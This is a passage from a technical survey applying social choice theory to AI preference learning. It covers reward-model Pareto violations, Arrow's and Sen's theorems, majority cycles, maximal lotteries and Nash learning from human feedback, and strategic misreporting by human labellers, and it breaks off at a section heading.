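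| Training method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, linear | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Least slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Least slack, with a penalty for shortfalls | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Total violations fell from 17.51% to 1.39%. The average slack was about 0.002, far below the bound of 10 for the least-slack version at this margin. However, the paper describes no test on held-out questions, so the figures measure how well θ fits preferences it was trained on. The comparison may also be unfair to Bradley–Terry, because its weights also had to stay between −1 and 1 and training could take at most 100 steps. A limit on θ caused the reversal in the one-voter example.

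The penalised slack method also lost its advantage on unanimous pairs in several tests with fewer features. With 250 features, for example, it still made fewer errors overall than Bradley–Terry but reversed 8.0% of unanimous preferences, compared with 6.3% for Bradley–Terry. A likely reason is that the slack method gives a unanimous pair no more weight than a 3–2 majority, while Bradley–Terry counts every vote.

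The Bradley–Terry results alone are some of the best evidence that the problem occurs outside constructed examples. The trained model reversed about one unanimous preference in 45 with all 768 features, and one in 12 with 150 features. Richer features help on this dataset, but no theorem guarantees that they will always be enough to prevent reversals.

### Many raters or a few principles

Pareto optimality applies only when all raters agree, and they often don't. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two public datasets of chatbot comparisons. Annotators disagreed on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. These figures exclude pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Most of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, rather than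 simple mistakes. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators choosing among four labels all agreed on 39% of items. The results on the Machine Deliberation data imply that the five raters were unanimous on roughly a quarter of pairs.

Unanimity becomes rarer as the number of raters grows. If 95% of a population prefers one response, five random raters will all choose it 77% of the time, but 100 raters will all choose it 0.6% of the time. The axiom will almost never apply to a system that learns from thousands of people.

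Halpern and colleagues defend studying unanimity anyway, because a method that violates it ignores the strongest possible sign of consensus. The reversals also don't depend on unanimity. If one of the 100 people in the four-response example preferred c to c′, Pareto optimality would no longer apply, but the trained reward model would still reverse the preference of the other 99.

Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the axiom is more relevant when the voters are written principles. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a list of principles guides the comparisons between responses. We can treat each principle as a voter that prefers whichever response follows it better. Three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, should often agree. All three would agree on a quarter of pairs even if their preferences were independent coin tosses.

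A reversal is also harder to justify in this setting. A developer might reasonably overrule some raters to reach a compromise, but has no obvious reason to give a lower reward to a response that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful. The four-response example still applies, with two principles weighted 80% and 20% replacing the two groups of people.

Hollender and Kraiczy also consider the linear model more realistic for principles than for people. They base this on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent some high-level concepts as directions in their feature space. A single direction may be a fair approximation for a concept like toxicity, but harmlessness covers many kinds of harm, and one direction might not capture them all.

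A developer who uses principles can also have AI judges cheaply compare the same two responses under every principle, then list the unanimous pairs and check whether the reward model reverses any of them. But agreement among principles does not imply agreement among people. Halpern and colleagues note that a constitution is itself the product of aggregating preferences over principles, and that somebody still has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

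## Arrow's theorem, majority cycles and random choice

The reversals in the previous section happened because a reward model uses the same parameters to score every response. A method that can return any ranking avoids that problem but still cannot satisfy every attractive axiom. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this in 1950, in the theorem that began modern social choice theory.

### Arrow's five requirements

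Arrow considered methods that turn a preference profile into one collective ranking, with ties allowed. If there are three or more alternatives, no method meets all five of these requirements:

- *All profiles allowed:* the method returns a ranking for any combination of individual rankings.
- *Transitive output:* if the collective ranking puts a at or above b, and b at or above c, it puts a at or above c.
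- *Pareto optimality:* if every voter prefers a to b, the collective ranking puts a above b.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* the collective order of a and b depends only on how voters rank a against b.
- *No dictator:* there is no voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.

Independence is the least obvious of these. Its appeal is that it rules out spoilers. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) illustrates this with an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump≻Kasich≻Rubio, 35% rank Kasich≻Trump≻Rubio and 25% rank Rubio≻Kasich≻Trump. Under plurality, Trump wins because Rubio is a spoiler, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to Trump. If the last group moved Rubio to the bottom, Kasich would win with 60% of first places, even though nobody had changed how they rank Kasich and Trump.

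The Borda count also violates independence. In the chatbot example, 51 people rank A≻B≻C and 49 rank B≻C≻A, and B wins by 149 points to 102. If the 49 ranked B≻A≻C instead, A would win by 151 to 149, even though nobody changed their ranking of A against B.

### Why the requirements conflict

A standard proof of Arrow's theorem uses groups of voters that can force a result. Suppose a group gets A ranked above B when all its members prefer A to B and everyone else prefers B to A. Now suppose each member ranks A≻B≻C and everyone else puts B first. The collective ranking puts A above B by assumption, and B above C because all voters prefer B to C. By transitivity, A is above C. Voters outside the group can rank A and C either way, so by independence the group can always force A above C. Repeating this step with other pairs gives the group control over every pair.

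Any group of two or more voters with this power contains a smaller group that also has it. Suppose 75 of 100 voters have it. Of these, 40 rank A≻B≻C and 35 rank B≻C≻A, while the other 25 voters rank C≻A≻B. All 75 prefer B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. If it ranks A at least as high as B, then A is above C, which only the 40 want. If it ranks B above A, only the 35 want that. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed over everyone else on one pair, so by the first step it controls every pair. Pareto optimality gives this power to the whole electorate, and we can keep splitting the controlling group until it has one member, who is a dictator.

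Giving up any one requirement makes the other four achievable.

| Method | Requirement it fails |
|---|---|
| Pairwise majority vote | Transitive output |
| Borda count | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Copying one annotator's ranking | No dictator |
| A fixed ranking chosen by the developer | Pareto optimality |
| Pairwise majority vote, used only when majorities don't cycle | All profiles allowed |

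Conitzer and colleagues note that a theorem similar to Arrow's holds for methods that only pick a winner, so a chatbot doesn't avoid the problem just because it needs one answer rather than a full ranking.

### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen proved a related result that doesn't use independence. His condition of *minimal liberalism* requires that at least two people each have the final say over some pair of alternatives that concerns only them, such as two colours for their own walls. No method of choosing can satisfy both minimal liberalism and Pareto optimality on every profile.

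Suppose a chatbot can write explicit fiction for Ann, for Ben or for neither. Ann would like it to write for neither, but would rather receive the fiction herself than let Ben have it. Ben would most like Ann to receive it, then himself, then neither. Whether each of them receives it is their own business, so Ann's preference makes "neither" beat "Ann", and Ben's makes "Ben" beat "neither". Both prefer "Ann" to "Ben", so "Ann" beats "Ben", and every option loses to another.

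A developer would probably let each user control their own settings. Ben would then get the stories and Ann would not, although both would prefer the reverse. This violates Pareto optimality, but many people would accept it, because the unanimous preference depends on what each wants for the other.

### Mishra's argument against universal alignment

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's and Sen's theorems to RLHF and concludes that it cannot align a system with everyone. Mishra infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while respecting democratic norms, and from Sen's theorem that a democratic version of RLHF can protect the private ethical preferences of at most one person. Mishra recommends that developers publish their voting rules and build models for specific groups of users.

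The argument from Arrow's theorem supports a weaker conclusion than "impossible" suggests. Borda, Copeland and Schulze all treat voters equally and fail independence, but they can rank the same responses differently. A developer therefore has to choose among them, which is a good reason to publish the rule. The theorem does not show how often violations of independence will occur or how much they will matter.

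Mishra's example for Sen's theorem doesn't work as printed. In it, a chatbot can say that a political party is fascist (1), that it is not fascist (2), or that its agenda is complicated (3). One annotator ranks these outputs 3≻1≻2 and the other ranks them 2≻3≻1. Mishra argues that liberal values put 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, but these two preferences are consistent and give the ranking 2≻3≻1. A contradiction arises only if the first annotator also gets to decide between 1 and 2. It's hard to see why either annotator should have the right to decide between any two outputs, since what a shared chatbot tells everyone about a party is not a private matter.

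Mishra's list of Arrow's requirements also omits the one that allows all profiles, which is unnecessarily strict for some questions.

### When preferences follow a line

Suppose people place the three chatbot answers on a line from least to most committal: the refusal (C), the balanced answer (B) and the partisan answer (A). Preferences are *single-peaked* if each person has a favourite point on the line and likes answers less as they get farther from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities then never cycle and that, apart from ties, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. On such profiles, majority voting meets Arrow's other four requirements.

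In the profile from the proof, only the 25 people who rank C≻A≻B have preferences that are not single-peaked. They want the chatbot to decline, but if it does answer, they want it to take a side. If they ranked C≻B≻A instead, B would beat A by 60 to 40 and C by 75 to 25.

This solution works if people disagree along one dimension, but chatbot responses usually differ in several ways. In the linear model of the previous section, two features are enough for voters to rank three responses in any order, so majority preferences can cycle.

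### Reading strength of preference from rankings

Arrow's framework also leaves out how strongly people feel. If we could measure everyone's utilities on a common scale, we could add them up and rank alternatives by the total. This would satisfy a version of all five requirements, since the order of a and b would depend only on people's utilities for those two. But we cannot recover a common scale from comparisons. Maskin points out that we can check whether someone prefers x to y by offering them the choice, but no similar experiment shows how strong the preference is. People would also have a reason to exaggerate their utilities, even with only two alternatives.

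Maskin instead infers strength of preference from rankings. If someone places z between x and y, the utility gap between x and y is probably larger than if z is above or below both. For example, if a person's three utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the expected gap is 1/2 with z in between and 1/4 otherwise. The inference requires only that, before the ranking is known, permuting the utilities among the alternatives doesn't change their joint probability.

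Maskin therefore proposes *modified independence of irrelevant alternatives*. The collective order of x and y must stay the same between two profiles if every voter ranks x and y the same way in both, with the same number of alternatives between them. The condition allows the change of winner in the Borda example, because the 49 voters ranked C between B and A in the first profile but not in the second. It still rules out plurality, because no Republican voter in Maskin's example ever ranks Rubio between Kasich and Trump.

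The Borda count satisfies all of Arrow's requirements except independence, and it satisfies a weaker form of independence. According to Maskin's theorem, it is the only continuous method that meets this weaker condition, allows all profiles, treats voters and alternatives equally, responds positively to support, and is consistent when electorates with identical rankings merge.

Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extended the result to finite groups by adding an axiom that limits the effect of small changes in preferences. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) also covers finite electorates, but only with four or more candidates. The supporting axioms matter more with three candidates. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructed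 methods that meet the modified condition and other sensible criteria but are far from Borda.

For AI alignment, the assumption that alternatives are interchangeable is a bigger problem. In an earlier section's example, everyone ranked a paraphrase, A′, just below A. This put A′ between A and B for the 51 supporters of A, which the Borda count scores as a stronger preference for A over B, even though the only change was the addition of a second version of A. Maskin's reasoning is therefore more convincing for a fixed list of candidates than for drafts from a language model.

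Weakening independence doesn't always lead to Borda, either. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) combines a different weakening with five common axioms and arrives at Split Cycle, which discards the narrowest majority in each cycle. In the 40–35–25 profile from the proof, Split Cycle elects A, while Borda elects B with 110 points to A's 105.

### Majority cycles

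That profile also shows what a single reward model cannot represent. In it, 65 people prefer A to B, 75 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A. To agree with all three majorities, a reward model would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), and no three numbers satisfy this. More data or more features would not help. Bradley–Terry training gives B a reward of 0.07, A 0 and C −0.27, which contradicts two of the three majorities. (The profile of 30%, 45% and 25% that Mishra uses to compare voting rules contains a cycle too.)

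If a reward model only has to score the majority's choice higher in each pair, and no pair is tied, it can succeed exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They also show that every longer cycle contains three responses that form a cycle. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and the cycle continues through other responses back to a. If c beats a, the three form a cycle. If a beats c, we can skip b and get a shorter cycle. Repeating this step eventually leaves a cycle of three.

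*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* studies a stricter requirement, that the reward model also reproduce the size of each majority. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds for a over c equal the odds for a over b times the odds for b over c. If 60% prefer a to b and 60% prefer b to c, the odds are 1.5 to 1 on each pair, so the model must predict odds of 2.25 to 1 for a over c, or 69%. If the actual share is different, no reward function fits all three pairs exactly, even when the majorities don't form a cycle.

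The paper splits the gap between a reward model and a perfect predictor into two parts. *Embedding loss* arises when the features can't distinguish responses that people judge differently. *Agreement cost* arises when no single score can reproduce the preferences that the features capture. Richer features reduce embedding loss but can increase agreement cost, because the model must then rank responses it could previously treat as identical. In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, agreement cost rose with the number of feature dimensions, and the sum of the two parts was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

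This is weak evidence for using poorer features. If the richer features include the poorer ones, a reward model can ignore the extra detail, so its best possible fit is at least as good as with the poorer features alone. The higher total loss probably comes from how the experiments fitted or restricted the rewards.

### How likely cycles are

For three responses, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of all possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce a cycle. The probability grows quickly with the number of responses. If at least three people each choose a ranking of n responses at random, the probability of a cycle is at least

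1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Three people with random rankings form a cycle on any given three responses once in 18 times. Among 16 responses, the number of drafts in the Habermas Machine, there are 560 sets of three, so we would expect about 31 cycles.

Real preferences are not random, so Liu and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for the Luce model, which generates rankings the same way as the Plackett–Luce model described earlier. The bound requires the responses' weights to stay between fixed positive limits as n grows.

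The theorem's cycles arise when the number of responses of similar quality grows while the number of people judging them stays limited. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* describes the result as one about a growing pool of annotators, but in the Luce model adding annotators tends to remove cycles. For a fixed list of responses with different weights, the majorities of a large enough group almost certainly follow the order of the weights, which contains no cycle. A Bradley–Terry reward equal to the logarithm of each weight reproduces the population's preferences exactly. The theorem therefore shows that a small panel's majorities will rarely fit a reward model, but not that the wider population's preferences are cyclic.

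There can also be an undisputed winner despite a cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner. They therefore also calculate how often such a winner exists. With three labellers and n responses, the probability shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses about halves it.

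There is little evidence on how often cycles occur in practice. Liu and colleagues cite a published case of cyclic preferences in real-world data, but neither their paper nor *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* counts majority cycles in people's preferences over language model responses. Agreement cost can't substitute for such a count, because it can be positive when there are no cycles.

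### Maximal lotteries

In the 40–35–25 profile, any single response we choose loses to another by at least 60 votes to 40. Choosing at random can avoid this. The mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s under the name *maximal lotteries*.

Write M(a, b) for the majority margin P(a≻b) − P(b≻a). A lottery p gives each response a probability. It is maximal if its expected margin against every other lottery q is at least zero:

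Σ p(a) · q(b) · M(a, b) ≥ 0

It is enough to check this against each single response, because every q is a mixture of them. In the example, M(A, B) = 0.30, M(B, C) = 0.50 and M(C, A) = 0.20. The expected margins of p are

- against A: 0.20 · p(C) − 0.30 · p(B)
- against B: 0.30 · p(A) − 0.50 · p(C)
- against C: 0.50 · p(B) − 0.20 · p(A)

All three are zero when p(A) = 50%, p(B) = 20% and p(C) = 30%, and every other lottery makes at least one of them negative. In a cycle of three responses, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

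A maximal lottery is a mixed strategy that never loses on average in a game similar to rock–paper–scissors. Two players each pick a response, and the player whose response the majority prefers wins the majority margin from the other. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a strategy always exists. If the number of voters is odd, there is exactly one maximal lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability.

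Maximal lotteries avoid Arrow's theorem because they don't produce a transitive ranking. The comparison between two lotteries depends only on how voters rank the responses in them, so a form of independence holds. These comparisons can cycle, but at least one lottery is always unbeaten.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Language models already choose their responses at random from a policy, so a lottery is a natural training target. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a method that uses no reward model. They train a preference model that takes two responses and predicts P(a≻b) directly, so it can represent cycles. They then look for the policy π with the best worst-case result against any rival policy π′:

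max over π, min over π′, of P(π≻π′)

Here P(π≻π′) is the probability that a random person prefers a response from π to one from π′. Since the expected margin equals 2 · P(π≻π′) − 1, maximising one also maximises the other. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* uses this connection to prove that, for a given prompt, the solution is the maximal lottery. The result also holds if people are sometimes indifferent, provided they then pick either response with equal probability. This assumption would fail if indifferent people tended to pick whichever response came first, so developers should randomise the order of the responses.

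In the example, the 50–20–30 policy wins 50% of its comparisons against every other policy. A policy that always gives the balanced answer wins only 35% of comparisons against one that always takes a side.

A language model can write too many different texts for developers to solve the game directly, so they approximate the solution by making policies compete. A policy that competes only against itself can cycle around the solution without converging. In Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, the current policy instead competes against a blend of itself and a fixed reference policy. Each round makes responses that beat the blend more likely. Munos and colleagues prove that Nash-MD converges when the policy can assign each response its own probability and training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

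Munos and colleagues tested several versions of their method on text summaries. With a large language model as the judge, the best version beat an RLHF baseline about 60% of the time. They caution that the experiment was meant to show that the method is practical, not that it is superior.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tested the voting properties more directly by training a small language model to name a favourite colour. On simulated votes from the five-person colour example in an earlier section, the model almost always answered red when trained with RLHF and blue, the majority's favourite, when trained with a Nash-style method. Without green as an option, it answered blue under both methods. When three voters' preferences formed a cycle, the model trained with the Nash-style method gave each colour about a third of the time, while the one trained with RLHF settled on green.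 These results confirm the theory for one prompt with three one-word answers, a much simpler task than training a chatbot.

### What the lottery guarantees

Nash learning without regularisation satisfies majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, and gives no probability to a response that everyone ranks below some other response. It also depends less on which pairs the developer shows to annotators. With enough data and a flexible preference model, how often annotators see a pair affects how accurately the developer can estimate P(a≻b), but not the true value of P(a≻b). In RLHF, by contrast, these frequencies are part of the voting rule. A later section covers a welfare guarantee that also favours maximal lotteries.

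In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) prove that two consistency axioms single out maximal lotteries under mild technical conditions. *Population-consistency* means that if two separate electorates would both choose a lottery, the combined electorate must choose it too. *Composition-consistency* concerns clones, which are alternatives that sit next to each other in everyone's ranking. Together, the clones must get the probability that one of them would get alone, and they must divide it as they would in an election among themselves. For example, if we add B′, a paraphrase of B, to the 40–35–25 profile and 60 people prefer B to B′, the lottery still gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30%, and B′ gets nothing.

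Brandl and Brandt show that no non-random method satisfies even the weaker pair of population-consistency and *cloning-consistency*, which requires only that clones not affect the probabilities of other alternatives. A developer who wants both axioms therefore has to accept some random choice, though not necessarily maximal lotteries. Choosing a random voter's favourite also satisfies both, but it would give C 25% of the probability in the example even if C lost to both other responses.

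### What the lottery costs

Under the 50–20–30 policy, two people who ask the same political question may get a partisan answer and a refusal. A user who wants the partisan answer can keep regenerating, with an 87.5% chance of seeing it at least once in three attempts. The balanced answer is the least likely of the three, so randomising between responses is not a way to find a compromise. Randomising is also hard to defend for one-off decisions with serious consequences, because the losing side can't expect a better result next time.

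A maximal lottery preserves minority preferences only if there is no Condorcet winner, although Liu and colleagues describe random policies as preserving them. In the original chatbot example, with its 51–49 split, the lottery always chooses A. Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash solution responds smoothly to changes in the population. In their example, with three types of people in almost equal numbers, a tiny change in the proportions can switch RLHF from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the Nash probabilities stay near one third. But the Nash solution can also change abruptly. Suppose some of the 35 people in the 40–35–25 profile switch from B≻C≻A to B≻A≻C. As C's 51–49 lead over A becomes a 51–49 lead for A, the lottery's probability of choosing A jumps from 61% to 100%.

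A response's probability can even rise when it loses support. If 20 of the 40 people who rank A≻B≻C change to A≻C≻B, B's lead over C shrinks from 50 points to 10. The lottery becomes A 17%, B 33% and C 50%. B's probability has risen from 20% to 33%, and A's has fallen from 50% to 17% although A's position is the same on every ballot. The lottery is therefore not monotonic, unlike Borda and Copeland. Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, which the next section explains using Gibbard's theorem.

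The guarantee about clones covers only exact clones. Halpern and colleagues note that a near-copy can change the lottery however close it is to the original. Suppose 51 of 100 people prefer A to B, so the lottery always chooses A. We then add a near-copy, A′, that 60 people slightly prefer to A. Two of the 51 dislike the new wording enough to rank A≻B≻A′, while everyone else keeps both versions on the same side of B. A beats B by 51 to 49, B beats A′ by 51 to 49, and A′ beats A by 60 to 40. B's probability rises from zero to 83%, and the two versions of A get about 8% each. A closer copy that lost no votes to B would keep B at zero, but could still take all of A's probability if a majority preferred its wording.

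### What regularisation changes

Developers rarely train towards the pure lottery. As in RLHF, they penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy μ, usually the model before preference training. The penalty applies to both players in the game, and Munos and colleagues prove that the new game has exactly one solution. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from game theory in which players choose better options more often but not always. The solution satisfies

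π(a) ∝ μ(a) · e^(λ · P(a≻π))

where P(a≻π) is the probability that a random person prefers a to a response from π, and a larger λ means a weaker penalty. The RLHF solution has the same form, with the reward r(a) in place of P(a≻π).

Suppose that before training, the model gives the balanced answer 80% of the time and each of the other two answers 10%. Solving the equation for the 40–35–25 profile then gives these policies.

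| | A (takes a side) | B (balanced) | C (declines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| λ = 10 | 31% | 66% | 3% |
| λ = 100 | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| No penalty | 50% | 20% | 30% |

With λ = 10, the balanced answer is still the most common, mainly because the model already produced it most often before the vote. A strong penalty can reduce the randomness that people might object to, but the result then depends heavily on a reference policy that nobody chose by vote. The penalty also weakens the axioms, since a Condorcet winner no longer gets all the probability, and any response that the reference policy can produce keeps some, even if everyone ranks it below another response.

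## Strategic answers

The guarantees described so far apply to the preferences people report. Someone who understands how a system combines those reports can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting.

In the chatbot example, 51 people rank A≻B≻C and 49 rank B≻C≻A, and the balanced answer B wins the Borda count by 149 points to 102. The 51 can make their favourite, A, win by pretending to like B least. If they all report A≻C≻B, A gets 102 points, C gets 100 and B gets 98, though 48 of them would be enough. This is risky because it leaves the refusal, C, close behind. If all 51 do it and three of the 49 respond by ranking C first, C wins with 103 points, although all 100 people prefer B to C.

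A voting rule is *strategyproof* if no single voter can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. The Borda count is not strategyproof. Suppose 47 people truly rank A≻C≻B, four rank A≻B≻C and 49 rank B≻C≻A. A and B tie with 102 points each, and any one of the four can make A win outright by moving B to last place.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that the only strategyproof voting rules are dictatorships if voters may have any ranking, the rule picks exactly one winner without using chance, and at least three alternatives can win. In a dictatorship, the same voter always gets their favourite of the possible winners.

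Rules that follow majorities are therefore also open to manipulation. In the previous section's profile, 40 people rank A≻B≻C, 35 rank B≻C≻A and 25 rank C≻A≻B. The Schulze method elects A, which the group of 35 ranks last. If they report C≻B≻A instead, C beats both other responses by 60 to 40 and wins. Under maximal lotteries, the same false report raises C's probability from 30% to 100%. If the 35 value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0, their expected value rises from 0.35 to 0.5.

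The theorem doesn't apply if only two alternatives can win, and simple majority rule is then strategyproof. It also doesn't apply if everyone's preferences are single-peaked. Suppose the system picks the median of people's reported favourites on a line from refusal to partisan answer. Someone who wants a more partisan answer than the median already counts on that side, so exaggerating does not move the median. Reporting a less partisan favourite can only move it away from what they want.

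Gibbard extended the theorem to rules that use chance in 1977. Such a rule is strategyproof if misreporting never raises a voter's expected utility, whatever utilities lie behind their ranking. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over rules that each either depend on a single voter's ballot or choose between two fixed alternatives. If there are at least three alternatives, and any alternative that everybody ranks first must win with certainty, the only strategyproof rule is *random dictatorship*, which draws a voter at random and picks that voter's favourite. In the 40–35–25 profile, A wins 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. Voters gain nothing by misreporting, because a ballot affects the result only if its voter is drawn, and then the alternative ranked first on it wins.

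### Comparisons as reports

Labellers can also misreport by answering as if they had a different parameter vector θ, a problem Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one example, the developer fits a θ to each labeller's answers and picks the response with the highest total reward. We can imagine that one labeller cares only about detail, with θ = (1, 0), and the other only about warmth, with θ = (0, 1). Response a has features (0.5, 0.5) and b has (0.75, 0).

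With honest answers, a wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth, answering as if their θ were (1, −1), a's total falls to 0.5 and b wins. This raises the first labeller's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller.

A labeller can even exploit a feature that nobody cares about. Suppose one person slightly prefers a response that happens to be full of bullet points, while everyone else prefers one that happens to have none. Nobody cares about the bullet points themselves, but that person can claim to love them and so change which response wins. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single labeller can destroy almost all of the achievable welfare in this way. This is a worst case, since the other labellers' preferences are so weak that one labeller's strongest permitted report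 equals all of theirs combined. But the false answers would also affect prompts that the labeller never saw, because the model generalises from them.

The simplest way to exaggerate a preference is to answer more consistently. If someone whose Bradley–Terry probability of picking a is 73% always picks it, the fitted model infers a much stronger preference. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that exaggerating always benefits the respondent in their model of pooled RLHF, and that the benefit grows with the exaggeration. Respondents can do this without knowing anyone else's answers.

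It's debatable whether this is dishonest. Kleine Buening and colleagues call labellers honest if their answers follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities for their true rewards. By that definition, a labeller who thinks carefully and always picks the response they prefer is misreporting.

If everybody answers with perfect consistency, nobody can exaggerate this way, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof. Their result is compatible with the Borda example because they assume a system that faces two options at a time and picks each with its fitted probability. Suppose such a system faces each of the three chatbot pairs once. On average, it picks A 1.02 times, B 1.49 times and C 0.49 times. If the 51 pretend to like B least, it still picks A 1.02 times, but B only 0.98 times and C 1.00 times. The lie only moves picks from B to C, which the 51 like less. A system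 that always gives the top-scoring response would switch from B to A, so the lie would benefit them. The guarantee therefore does not carry over to a policy that training pushes hard towards high reward.

### When both sides exaggerate

Feffer and colleagues ask what happens if everyone is strategic and the system averages preference vectors, as in the Moral Machine work. They model a majority and a minority, each with one true vector shared by its members. Each group reports a vector of length 1, and the system follows the direction of the weighted average. Each group wants that direction to be as close as possible to its true vector. In a *pure equilibrium*, each group settles on one report, and neither can gain by changing its report while the other group's stays the same.

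The majority can always cancel out the minority's report. Suppose the majority is 60% of the population and its true vector is (1, 0). If the minority reports (0, 1), the majority can report (0.75, −0.67). The average is then (0.45, 0), which points in the majority's true direction. Since the majority can do this for any minority report, it wins every dispute in any pure equilibrium.

Feffer and colleagues prove that, with two features, a pure equilibrium exists exactly when the angle between the groups' true vectors is less than

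180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α))

where α is the minority's share of the population. The limit is 138° for a 40% minority and 106° for a 49% minority. Beyond it, the minority can always pull the average away from the majority's vector and closer to its own. The majority then has a reason to pull it back, and the groups never settle.

The Moral Machine vectors that Baharav and colleagues compared were only 21° apart on average, well within these limits. Two groups that close together would have few disputes, but the minority would lose all of them. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that a group's members would not need to coordinate if they knew the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. In a large population, however, one person's report barely moves the average, so few people would have much reason to work out the best lie.

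### Medians instead of averages

Strategyproofness can greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method of learning from k labellers achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible welfare. Suppose each of 100 labellers has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them. They all value the same second choice at 0.99 and everything else at almost nothing. The shared second choice is worth 99 in total, and each favourite about 1. Random dictatorship always picks a favourite. A rule that chooses between two fixed responses will probably miss the shared second choice too, if many responses could have filled that role. By Gibbard's theorem, a strategyproof method can only mix rules like these.

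Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the worst case, in which labellers may have any preferences over many responses, by restricting the problem. Their method fits a weight vector θ to each labeller's answers and takes the median of each weight separately. To allow for estimation error, it then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. They assume that a policy can adjust every feature independently of the others. The decision on each feature then depends only on whether its median weight is positive or negative, so it becomes a majority vote between more and less of that feature, and a labeller who exaggerates a weight without changing its sign casts the same vote.

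Estimation errors still leave some room for manipulation. If a labeller's comparisons cover the range of possible policies well, the most they can gain by manipulating is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeller. Four times as many comparisons would halve this maximum.

This method has several drawbacks. A chatbot can't make its answers as short as possible and as thorough as possible at the same time, so the assumption about features is unrealistic. The method may also need a lot of data. The bound on lost welfare has two terms, √(d/k) and k√(d/n). With 10 features and 100 labellers, the second term becomes as small as the first only after about a million comparisons per labeller, if we ignore constants. (The actual loss may be far below the bound.)

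The proof also assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as more labellers take part, which is true of symmetric distributions but not in general. In an earlier example, 60 voters had θ = +2 and 40 had θ = −4, so the median was +2 and the average was −0.4. Sampling more voters from the same population would not close that gap. Feffer and colleagues add that when there are two groups and the median is used, the majority wins every dispute even if everyone is honest.

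### Separate votes and random dictatorship

Wojtowicz and colleagues achieve exact strategyproofness under different assumptions. Their system makes a series of choices between two options, and a person's welfare is the average of their utilities from those choices. A separate vote settles each choice, and each person's reported θ determines how they vote on all of them. Since each vote has only two options, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply, and reporting θ honestly casts the vote the person wants every time. The votes can use simple majority or any rule under which extra support never hurts an option and unanimous choices win.

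Drawing a random person to make each choice also fits this description, and has the same expected effect as random dictatorship. Developers would not have to draw anybody, because Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model with suitably random answers can give everyone the same expected welfare, or come as close to it as we like.

In the worst case, random dictatorship loses almost all of the achievable welfare. This can happen when a few people care strongly about something and most people weakly prefer the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues also used real people's choices to estimate the loss, measuring welfare relative to deciding everything by coin toss.

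| Choices about | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 60 points |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Moral Machine dilemmas | 41.8% | 41 points |

A margin of 52 points is a 76–24 split, so a randomly drawn person overrules the majority 24% of the time. Simple majority voting on each choice is just as strategyproof and would probably lose less welfare, but the minority would then lose every vote. The estimates also use the length of θ to compare how strongly different people feel, which can't be determined from their choices alone, as explained earlier.

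### Charging for influence

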